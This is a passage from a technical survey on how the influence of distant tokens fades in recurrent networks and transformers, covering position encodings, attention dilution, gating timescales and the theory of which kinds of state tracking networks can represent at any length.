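Part of the disagreement comes from curve fitting. For example, a profile with p = 0.8 and a floor one hundredth the size of β falls to 8.9% of its 10-token value by 1,000 tokens. A plain power law fitted to those two points would have an exponent of about 0.53, so a steep curve with a floor can describe nearly the same data as a shallow curve without one.

The studies also summarise their data differently. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* uses the median, which largely ignores rare cases of very strong influence such as the chapter heading. Maiorca and colleagues use an average, which includes them. If strong links account for more of the influence at long range than at short range, the average falls more slowly than the median. Barenholtz's contextual persistence function, which had an exponent of about 1, measures a different quantity because it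 excludes whatever distant words contribute regardless of their order.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a model two different prompts and followed both with the same human-written text. Because the continuation was identical, any later difference between the model's internal states had to come from the prompts. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, this difference shrank with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7 in all but the first layers. Prompts that differed more produced a bigger difference, but the exponent hardly changed. In the last layer listed for the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

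The decay was not always a clean power law. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, to a local exponent of 0.23 to 0.57 depending on the layer. Xiang ruled out three explanations, including sampling error and the structure of the text. In the first layer he traced the slowdown to attention that oscillates with distance. A floor like γ would also flatten the curve at long distances. This flattening is another reason not to extrapolate these exponents to long documents.

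### A property of the text or of the model

Dependence in text also falls with distance, so the decay of influence could simply reflect the passage the model is reading. Shuffling the tokens tests this, because a random order removes any link between dependence and distance. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* found that influence still followed a power law after shuffling, even though the model could no longer predict the text well. The decay must therefore come largely from the model's weights. Models with random weights did not show it, so it comes from training rather than from the network design alone, presumably because near tokens are usually more useful than distant ones in the training text. Confirming this explanation would require training the same network on text with a different pattern of dependence.

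Xiang's results qualify this, since the text after a prompt has some effect on how fast the prompt's influence fades. When he shuffled the sentences of the continuation rather than its individual tokens, the influence faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained models. In the last layer of Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, the exponent for a one-word change fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives these layers relevant recent material to attend to, but he did not test this.

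Xiang also found that untrained models forget, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, which seems to contradict the gradient study. The difference probably comes from the setup. An untrained transformer gives nearly equal weight to every token it can see. A gradient profile compares the tokens before a single prediction, so equal weights produce a flat line. In Xiang's experiment, the prompt stays at the beginning and the text after it grows with distance, so the prompt's share of the weight shrinks even when all weights are equal. The next section covers this dilution.

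The text has a larger role in determining which tokens matter than in determining how influence falls with distance. Maiorca and colleagues removed the effect of position and compared which tokens had the most influence on 16 models in each document. The models largely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between each model and the consensus of the others.

The shuffling result suggests that a model may learn from ordinary text to give distant tokens less weight, and then do the same with a serialised record such as a list of moves, where distance has little to do with relevance. But this describes typical tokens, and the chapter heading shows that a particular token can stay influential at a distance.

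### Position encodings

Attention alone ignores word order, so designers add information about position. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, compared two common methods. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between them depends on their distance apart. ALiBi lowers the attention score as distance grows. They trained one transformer with each method, two recurrent networks (Mamba-2 and mLSTM) and two hybrids that combine attention with recurrence. All six had about half a billion parameters and trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens.

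Sun and Hsieh took text from books and shuffled everything before a boundary, which they moved step by step toward the end. They compared the model's internal states for the final tokens with and without the shuffling by measuring how closely the two states pointed in the same direction. They then subtracted the average similarity between states for different tokens, because in some models all states point roughly the same way.

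With ALiBi and the recurrent networks, shuffling distant text had almost no effect on the states, which shifted sharply only when the boundary of the shuffled text came close to the final tokens. On texts longer than those it had trained on, the RoPE transformer responded about equally to changes anywhere in the text. Its perplexity rose sharply at these lengths, and Sun and Hsieh attribute this uniform response to noise. In the hybrids, the change grew steadily as the boundary moved closer to the final tokens, and perplexity stayed relatively low.

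Sun and Hsieh also tested more than 40 values of the RoPE setting that controls how quickly the match between tokens weakens with distance, all on the same model. Versions with the same perplexity could differ widely in how well they retrieved a fact from a long text, so models with the same average loss may use distant context differently.

### Larger models

In the 2018 study, changing the LSTM's size changed its perplexity but not the shape of its curve of loss against context length. More recently, Maiorca and colleagues found that influence decays more slowly in larger models. If the whole range of their exponents were due to size, influence at 1,000 tokens would rise from 4.6% of its value at 10 tokens in the smallest models to 10% in the largest. They scaled each profile to add up to one, so slower decay means that distant tokens have a larger share of the total influence. The absolute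 effect of those tokens could stay the same or even shrink.

Xiang's figures for the last layer point the same way, but the differences are small:

| Model | Parameters | Exponent in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 1 billion | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.55 |

In the middle layers there was no consistent trend, and Xiang saw no qualitative change between the Pythia sizes.

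Sun and Hsieh compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on random sequences that contained a regularly repeating string. In short sequences, the pattern affected the larger model's internal states less than the smaller model's, but the difference disappeared as the sequences grew. The evidence therefore supports a modest shift of influence towards distant tokens in larger models, but it comes mostly from models far smaller than those in current products.

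### Averages and exceptions

Most of these curves show averages or medians, which can hide exceptions. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) studies a model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The average influence of distant tokens fell quickly, but the largest influence did not.

Reasoning that a model writes out step by step has a similar pattern. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suppressed one step at a time in three versions of a model, each with a different kind of further training, and measured how far the predictions for each later step shifted. The shift exceeded a small threshold for more than 91% of pairs of neighbouring steps, but for only 17% to 26% of pairs at least 11 steps apart, depending on the version.

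### Sensitivity and correct use

A gradient norm measures how strongly a model responds to a token, not whether the response is right. A model that became less accurate by using an early token could score as high as one that used the token correctly. On over-long texts, for example, the RoPE transformer is highly sensitive to early tokens but predicts poorly.

Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. If a text states a fact twice, altering either statement alone may change nothing, because the model can rely on the other. Gradients of log-probability are also affected by the model's confidence. They depend on the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so they approach zero when the model is almost certain and right. An early move that fully determines a later prediction could therefore have a tiny gradient. Maiorca and colleagues partly avoid this by scaling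 the influences for each prediction to add up to one, which preserves their relative sizes.

An early token can also influence a prediction for shallow reasons. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) develops a way to remove one token's contribution from a model's final internal state and measure how the next word's probability changes. The strongest influences came mainly from words that often occur together. Grammatical links and references to the same person or thing came second, and common word pairings and repetition largely explained even the model's apparent grasp of those.

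In the chess record from the first section, Black's rook can move from h8 to h7 only because the pawn left h7 many moves earlier. Suppose a gradient shows that the old move h7h6 strongly influences the prediction of h7 as the rook's destination. The model may have computed that the square is empty, or it may give h7 a higher probability because that token has already appeared in the record. Telling these apart requires comparing the model's predictions with the actual position on the board.

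## Why recurrent networks and transformers lose distant detail

Recurrent networks and transformers lose distant detail for different reasons. In a recurrent network, each update of the hidden state can weaken or overwrite early information. A transformer can attend to every earlier position, but each prediction has to divide a fixed total of attention among them and compress the result into a single vector. Most proofs of these limits assume simplified networks, so they may not apply to real ones.

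### A product of many factors

The basic problem appears even in a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, whose state is hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ), where w and u are learned numbers. A small change in one state changes the next state by w(1 − hₜ²) times as much, because 1 − hₜ² is the slope of tanh at that point. Over n steps, the change is multiplied by n such factors. If every factor is 0.9, a change shrinks to 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps. If every factor is 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

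In a network with many units, each factor is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which every number in the new state responds to every number in the old one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a limit on the product, which in simplified notation is

‖∂hₜ / ∂hₖ‖ ≤ (γσ)^(t−k)

Here σ is the largest factor by which the recurrent weight matrix can stretch a vector, and γ is the steepest slope of the squashing function. This slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Influence therefore fades exponentially, whatever the text, if σ is below 1 in a tanh network or below 4 in a sigmoid network. Above these thresholds, influence can grow, but does not always.

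The same product appears in the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, and its shrinking there is called the vanishing gradient problem. A distant token contributes almost nothing to the adjustment, so the network does not learn to use it, even where it would have improved the prediction. Pascanu and colleagues dealt with exploding gradients by clipping, which scales a gradient down when its length passes a threshold. Clipping cannot restore a contribution that has shrunk to almost zero, so they also added a soft constraint that discourages vanishing.

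### Gates and their timescales

The LSTM, the gated network from the previous section, replaces repeated multiplication by a weight matrix with a more direct update of its memory:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ uₜ

The forget gate fₜ, a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content uₜ enters. If the forget gate stays at a constant value f, an input's contribution after k steps is f^k times its original size. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this decay as having a timescale of about 1/(1 − f) steps. The table applies the formula to the pawn move h7h6 from the first section, 160 tokens back.

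| Forget gate | Timescale in steps | Contribution left after 160 steps | Slope of the gate, f(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.25 |
| 0.73 | 3.7 | less than 10⁻²¹ | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20% | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 85% | 0.0010 |

The first two rows are common starting values before training. For the model to remember the pawn move, training has to push the gate very close to 1, but the last column shows that the gate responds less to training the closer it gets. Gu and colleagues added a second gate that lets the effective value reach 0.99 when the original gate is at 0.9. The modified LSTM solved artificial memory tasks that the standard one could hardly learn, and it also predicted Wikipedia text better.

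They also changed the starting values, drawing each unit's forget gate f evenly from 0 to 1. Each unit still forgets exponentially, keeping a fraction f^k of its state after k steps, but the average of f^k over that range is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law with an exponent of about 1. If training leaves a similarly wide spread of timescales, this would explain why the networks without attention in the previous section showed power-law influence rather than exponential decay.

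### What a fixed-size summary can hold

Even with perfect gates, a recurrent network cannot store more than its state can hold. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for copying a random string. A state of b bits can take only 2^b values, so if there are more possible strings than values, some strings must lead to the same state, and the network produces the same copy for all of them. For strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D, the chance of a correct copy is therefore less than 2^b / D^L. This holds for any network with a fixed-size state, regardless of its parameter count or training.

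In practice, this limit is high. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But in the experiments, recurrent networks failed far below their capacity. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a recent recurrent design, with about 160 million parameters each, to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. As the strings grew past 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Fifty random letters contain only about 235 bits, so Mamba had ample capacity but had not learned a method that works at other lengths.

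At every size tested, pretrained Pythia models also beat Mamba models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book included in the input, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

The theorem concerns random strings, and a chess game is a less demanding case. The board has 64 squares with 13 possibilities each, so its contents fit into about 237 bits however long the game is. A recurrent network could therefore discard the moves and keep only the current board, if it learned to update the board correctly. It would need to keep the whole record if someone might later ask about any detail of it, such as which piece moved twentieth.

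Transformers copy by looking up the last few symbols in the earlier text and writing whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings this way, with errors only where a short sequence of symbols repeats. In their tests, copying failed when the repeated stretches were too long for the lookup to tell them apart. Records often contain such repeats, such as a grid with many identical rows.

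### Attention shared among more positions

Softmax makes a transformer's attention weights add up to one, so each additional position takes some weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all attention scores stay within a fixed range, every weight eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of positions. The scores stay within a fixed range in any transformer whose layers are continuous functions and whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary.

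How soon this matters depends on the spread δ, the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The most favourable case is one relevant token with the highest score and n − 1 others that all have the lowest. The relevant token's weight is then

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

Veličković and colleagues measured spreads in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their weights separately. In Gemma 2B, which has about two billion parameters, the average spread across heads was 5.69 and the largest was 14.78. The formula gives these upper limits on the weight of a single token:

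| Positions | Average head (δ = 5.69) | Widest head (δ = 14.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |

Keeping half the attention weight on one of n tokens requires a spread of ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000, so a modest increase in spread compensates for a much longer text. Gemma 7B had nearly the same average spread as Gemma 2B, 5.82, but its widest head reached 32.74. A few heads with wide spreads may be enough to retrieve a fact, so the average spread is a poor guide to whether a model can do so.

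Tied attention scores are harder to overcome. If twenty moves in a chess record mention the same square and all get the same score, none of them can receive more than 5% of the weight, however far that score is above the rest. The head then has to use position to pick out the latest move.

Some designers counter dilution by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Qwen uses a factor proportional to ln n, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, uses (ln n)². Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified layer in which each token scores 1 against itself and ρ against every other token. They multiplied the scores by γ ln n and found a threshold at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. With 10,000 tokens and γ = 1, each token then places 1% of its attention on itself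 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With γ = 3, it places 99% on itself, and almost no information passes between tokens.

The threshold remained proportional to ln n when they let the similarities vary within a range, but their layer has no learned queries, keys or values. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes the same two ways to fail, nearly uniform weights and collapse onto the single closest key. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right factor is determined by how many competing scores lie close to the highest one, so a factor that works for prose may be wrong for a record full of similar entries.

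### Distance in the position encoding

ALiBi, introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), makes attention favor recent tokens. Each head subtracts md from its score for a token d positions back, where m is fixed for each head and ranges from 1/2 to 1/256 across eight heads. This multiplies the token's weight, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, by e^(−md). In the head with the smallest m, the factor is 0.54 at 160 tokens but only 0.0004 at 2,000. In the head with the largest m, it is already below 10⁻³⁴ at 160 tokens.

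Press and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the ALiBi position encoding on 1,024-token sequences. On 2,048-token sequences, it predicted text as well as a model with an older position encoding trained at that length. This robustness probably comes partly from making little use of distant text, since shuffling that text hardly affected the ALiBi network in Sun and Hsieh's test.

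RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in the query and the key, each pair at its own speed. Each pair adds a term to the score that depends on the distance d:

κ cos(ωd − ψ)

Here κ is the product of the lengths of the two pairs, ω is the speed of rotation, and ψ depends on the angle between the pairs before rotation. The speeds usually range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. If the pairs are aligned before rotation, the slowest term falls from κ at distance zero to 0.54κ at 10,000 tokens.

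This decay is often used to explain why RoPE is useful, but the decay depends on the starting angle. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proved that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at that distance. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes that RoPE can favour some positions over others, but not necessarily recent or early ones.

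Long texts cause a different problem. At the slowest speed, a matching key makes half a turn after about 31,400 tokens and then contributes −κ, the lowest possible value. Llama 3, with a context of 128,000 tokens, slows the rotation to about 1/500,000 radians per token, so the same key still contributes 0.998κ at that distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved that a head with a single speed cannot keep its attention on one target in a sufficiently long text. Real heads combine many speeds, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. When the researchers trained two-billion-parameter models with the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, perplexity fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44 on one dataset.

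### Many inputs, one final vector

The next-token prediction depends on a single vector, the final internal state at the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, 2024) studied how strongly this vector can respond to each input token. Information can move to any later position in each layer, so it can reach the end by many routes. Their upper bound on the response to a token adds up all these routes, each weighted by the attention along it.

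In a four-layer network, a token 100 places before the end has 176,851 routes to the final vector, while the last token has only one. The bound on how strongly the final vector can respond to each token therefore gives early tokens more chances to affect it. The bound assumes that attention weights do not depend on the input, and it is only an upper limit, so the actual response may be smaller. All these routes end in one vector, and over-squashing is the loss of information that results when too much has to fit into it.

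In tests, Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, had more trouble retaining the last token of a sequence than the first. Asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in zero, it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first.

They also proved that a sequence and a copy of it with the last token repeated once more can become impossible to tell apart. As the sequences grow, the difference between their final vectors shrinks towards zero, assuming position information fades with distance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the two vectors are the same and the model must give the same answer for both.

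RoPE does not always satisfy the fading assumption, but Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE, still came close to this limit on a sequence of about 50 repeated 1s. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the model's vectors apart. A grid row with 50 empty cells is a similar input, and one extra cell would shift everything after it by a column.

### The pull towards the first token

Attention across several layers favours the beginning of a text. Suppose three tokens each give equal weight to themselves and everything before them. After one layer, the third token's state is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. But the second token's state is now half token 1, so after two layers the third token's state is 61% token 1, 28% token 2 and 11% token 3. After four layers the shares are 89%, 10% and 1%.

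Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 100%. This happens because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and softmax never gives any of these tokens exactly zero weight. The proof covers networks with one head per layer, bounded weights and no residual connections, the links that carry each token's own state past the attention step.

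Distance penalties pull the other way. With an ALiBi-style penalty m, Wu and colleagues proved that after t further layers a token's share at distance x is proportional, up to constant factors, to

C(t + x, x) e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) counts the possible routes. The exponential favours near tokens, but the number of routes grows with distance. The expression peaks at x = t / (e^m − 1). For t = 12, the peak is about 18 tokens back at the strongest penalty and about 3,000 at the mildest. They found the same trade-off for RoPE, in a simplified case with only the slowest rotation.

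In small trained networks that had to find a label among eight examples, adding layers strengthened the preference for early positions when there were no residual connections. With residual connections, which real models use, adding layers sometimes strengthened this preference and sometimes weakened it. The networks showed the "lost in the middle" pattern, with accuracy highest at both ends and lowest in the middle, only when the answers in the training data were at the first and last positions.

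*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) extended the analysis to any pair of positions. Attention controls how much a token draws directly from an early token, but it cannot separate out what later tokens have already absorbed from that early token. Lee and Clark suggest that tokens in the middle carry information for many other pairs of positions and lose some of their own detail. This would fit the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but it is a conjecture from an upper bound. Indirect routes can also help with a chess record, because a later token could pick up the fact that the pawn is on h6 and pass it on.

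### Length, depth and model size

In the limits these theorems describe, the first token's share goes to zero as the text grows at fixed depth, and to one as the depth grows at fixed length. With equal weights and one layer, its share at position n is 1/n. With two layers it is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, or 0.75% instead of 0.1% at position 1,000. Each additional layer slows the decline further, which may be why the influence of a prompt in Xiang's untrained models fell with exponents well below 1. A model with a few dozen layers that reads 100,000 tokens is in neither limit, and its trained attention is far from uniform, so the theorems cannot predict how often it will lose a particular fact.

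Larger models do not necessarily retain distant detail better. Doubling a recurrent network's state doubles the number of random tokens it can store, but the copying experiments show that the extra capacity does not help if the network has not learned to use it. A deeper transformer has more paths for early information, but also a stronger bias towards the first few tokens. A larger transformer may have sharper attention heads, as Gemma 7B did, but increasing its size does not remove ties between similar entries.

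### Characters and patches

A character-level model splits an English passage into four to five times as many positions as a token-level model does, and every mechanism above depends on distance in positions. In the chess example the factor is 2.5, because h7h6 lies 160 tokens or 400 characters back. An LSTM unit with a forget gate of 0.99 keeps 20% of the move's contribution after 160 steps, but only 1.8% after 400. The mildest ALiBi penalty reduces the move's weight to 54% at 160 positions and 21% at 400. Training can partly make up for this, for example by pushing the gate closer to 1, but the gate then responds even less to further training.

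Some byte-level models shorten the distance by grouping neighbouring bytes into patches (in English text, a byte is normally one character). A small encoder reads the bytes, a large main network processes the patches, and a decoder turns its output into predictions for single bytes. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) builds on one such model, the Byte Latent Transformer, which divides N bytes into about N/4 patches. A small separate model estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and patches are longer where the text is more predictable.

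The Byte Latent Transformer matches token-based models at scale. With patches averaging four bytes, 10,000 characters of web text become about 2,500 positions, compared with about 2,100 tokens, so patching removes most of the extra distance that comes from reading bytes. The saving would probably be smaller for a chess record, since moves are harder to predict than the endings of English words.

Longer patches shorten the distance further but create a delay. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) uses the term "patch lag" for the gap between the byte the model is predicting and the latest patch-level information available. In a chess record, a move takes five characters including its space. With eight-byte patches, the decoder may have to predict where a piece goes before the main network has processed which square it is leaving. The decoder has access to the recent bytes, but must combine them with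 board information that the main network computed before the move began.

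## Which kinds of state a network can track at any length

Fading influence does little harm in ordinary prose, but in some tasks early input matters as much as recent input. In parity, a model reads a sequence of ones and zeros and decides whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any digit changes the answer, even one 10,000 places back. If the digits are random, the others give no clue to a missing one, so a network that loses track of a single distant digit is right only half the time, even if it uses the recent ones perfectly.

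A series of swaps has the same property. Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Swapping a with b and then b with c leaves the values 2, 3, 1. Skipping the first swap leaves 1, 3, 2, and reversing the order of the swaps leaves 3, 1, 2. A swap moves values without erasing any, so an early mistake still makes the final values wrong even if every later step is correct.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity, defined in the first section as the number of steps at which a change would alter the final answer, equals the sequence length for parity. It is much smaller for a single variable when each step writes A, writes B or does nothing, with equal probability. Only the last write and the idle steps after it matter, since an extra write at one of those idle steps could change the value. There are 1.5 such steps on average, whether the sequence has 20 steps or 20,000.

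These examples represent two general types. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* draws on a theorem that separates them by whether the state can cycle. Repeatedly flipping a switch makes it alternate for ever, and in tasks that allow this, sensitivity grows in proportion to the sequence length. Repeatedly writing the same value changes nothing after the first time, and in tasks where every repeated update settles like this, the share of steps that matter shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. The theorem must concern averages over many sequences, because even an easy task has a few sensitive ones, such as a record where nothing has happened yet and any step could change the result.

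### Four levels of state tracking

The same paper sorts tasks into four levels, which correspond to four ways of changing a variable in a program.

| Level | Example | Technical name | How to find the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | r-trivial | Find any line that sets x |
| Overwrite by value | x = 4, later x = 2 | aperiodic | Find the latest line that sets x |
| Update from the variable's own value | x = x + 5 | soluble | Add up all changes since x last received a fixed value |
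| Swap variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | general finite | Follow each value through every exchange, in order |

The right to castle in chess works like a write-once variable, since a player who loses it never gets it back. Parity belongs to the third level, because each 1 in the sequence adds one to a counter that resets to zero when it reaches two.

The classification comes from algebra. Two updates performed in sequence amount to a single combined update. A set of updates that is closed under this operation and includes doing nothing is a monoid, and tracking the state means working out the combined effect of the whole sequence. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid breaks down into a chain of simple parts, each of which can react to the state of the parts before it. Each part is one of four kinds: a latch that closes once, a flip-flop that remembers the latest write, a counter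 that wraps round after a prime number of steps, or one of certain groups of rearrangements that do not break down further and in which order matters. The hardest part in the chain determines the level.

The smallest of these indivisible groups consists of permutations of five objects. Permutations of up to four objects break down into counters, so they belong to the third level. Theorists therefore use the 120 permutations of five objects as the standard test of the hardest level.

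### What a transformer can represent

In this theory, a network solves a task if one fixed set of weights gives the right answer for sequences of any length. Proving that a network can solve a task shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for recurrent networks.

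For a write-once variable, a transformer needs one attention head that attends to any earlier line setting the variable. If the variable can be overwritten, several lines can match equally well, and the head must attend to the latest one. The proof adds to each score a small bonus that grows with position, so the latest matching line scores highest.

In the proof for a running total that wraps round at a prime p, the network counts how often each number has occurred so far instead of updating the total step by step. It takes the remainder of each count after division by p, multiplies each remainder by its number, adds the results and takes the remainder once more. This takes eight layers at any length, and it works because the order of additions does not matter. The method fails for swaps because two sequences with the same counts can have different outcomes, as in the example at the start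 of this section.

Counting also requires precise numbers. A head that averages over n positions must distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, and the gap shrinks as the sequence grows. The tie-breaking bonus has the same problem, because the bonuses for neighbouring positions get closer together. The results therefore depend on how many bits the network uses for each number.

| Network | Precision | Tasks it can track at every length |
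|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Fixed number of bits | Write-once tasks |
| Standard transformer | Extra bits inside the attention sum only | Write-once tasks and some overwriting tasks |
| Standard transformer | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | No swapping tasks*; reach within the other levels not fully known |
| Idealised transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring positions | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | All tasks of the first three levels, no swapping tasks* |
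| Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues only | Fixed number of bits | All overwriting tasks and some self-updating tasks |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed number of bits | All four levels |

The asterisks mark limits that rest on an unproved assumption, explained in a later subsection. The first row also depends on how the arithmetic is done. With ordinary rounding and left-to-right addition, a transformer with a fixed number of bits can also do some overwriting tasks. Theorists expect trained transformers to generalise to longer sequences on the tasks in the second row, which do not include all overwriting tasks.

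### Recurrent networks and negative eigenvalues

Recurrent networks update a state at every step, which seems to suit them to this kind of problem. But many recent designs use a linear update so that training can process all steps in parallel, and this restricts what the state can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that common state-space models, a family of linear recurrent networks that includes Mamba, have limits similar to those of transformers. It also shows that composing permutations of five objects reduces to tracking a chess position, which puts chess, the subject of the next section, at the hardest level.

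Gated DeltaNet is a newer linear design. Its state is a table of numbers S, and each step updates it by

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Here k is a key of length one, v is the new value, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged, and α is a gate that can shrink the whole state. The write strength β controls what happens to the old content stored under k. At β = 0 the content stays, and at β = 1 the step overwrites it with v.

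At β = 2 the step reverses the sign of the old content. Suppose the key is (1, −1)/√2 and the value v is zero. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ then has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying the state by it swaps the first two rows of the table. Swapping two variables therefore takes a single step, and a series of swaps can produce any rearrangement. The eigenvalues of I − βkkᵀ, the factors by which it scales particular directions, are 1 and 1 − β, so a sign reversal requires a negative eigenvalue.

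*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2025) proves that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity. If β lies between 0 and 1, each step can only shrink the content stored under the key k, so repeating the step makes the state settle instead of alternating as parity requires.

Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a network that rounds can escape the limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example with the key (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1. Without rounding, applying the step a second time changes nothing. If the network rounds every product to two decimal places, the state (0.12, 0.15) becomes (0.11, 0.16), and the next step changes it back. The state keeps alternating, so it records whether the number of steps is odd or even. The example shows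 that the strict limit no longer holds on real hardware, but it does not show that trained networks use such a fragile method.

Even with negative eigenvalues, a fixed-size state is subject to the capacity limit described in the previous section. A record that keeps introducing new variables eventually exceeds that limit.

### The unproved assumption

The claim that transformers cannot track swaps at every length depends on a conjecture about circuits, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. In a TC⁰ circuit, each gate tests whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Its number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, but its number of layers stays fixed. An NC¹ circuit uses gates with two inputs, and its number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the length.

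An NC¹ circuit can track a sequence of swaps by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, until one rearrangement remains. A sequence of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. TC⁰ circuits can compute anything computed by a transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can compose permutations of five objects at every length.

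Most theorists believe the conjecture, but the known results are far from a proof. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has proved that any explicit function is beyond TC⁰ circuits of more than a small constant depth. The best lower bound for parity listed in *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, is that a threshold circuit with d layers needs about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires. For three layers the exponent is 1.07, which is fewer than three wires per digit for a million digits. The conjecture would follow from a bound of the same form for a problem as hard as composing permutations, if the bound held with every base above 1 in place of 2.41.

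The conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ may not stay open for long, because complexity theory is changing quickly. On 25 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described several major questions that AI had just answered, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication but not TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If the conjecture were false, the limit on swaps would lose its proof, though transformers would not necessarily be able to track them. The limits on transformers with a fixed number of bits do not depend on the conjecture.

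### Shortcuts and the cost of many lengths

The theorem also does not rule out tracking state over long sequences in practice. Combining 64,000 steps in pairs takes 16 rounds, and large models have dozens of layers, so a transformer that used one or two layers per round could handle a sequence of this length.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied shortcuts, which compute the effect of many steps in a few layers instead of going through the steps in order. Transformers learn shortcuts like the pairing scheme for lengths within their training range, but a shortcut that works for sequences of 20 steps may fail at 21. For example, a network could compute parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, by measuring the share of ones and learning which shares mean an odd number. But a share of one half means five ones in a sequence of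 ten, which is odd, and ten ones in a sequence of twenty, which is even, so the network needs a separate rule for each length.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data this takes. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a number between 2 and 100 and to compose permutations of five objects. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs succeeded on new sequences of the same lengths. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

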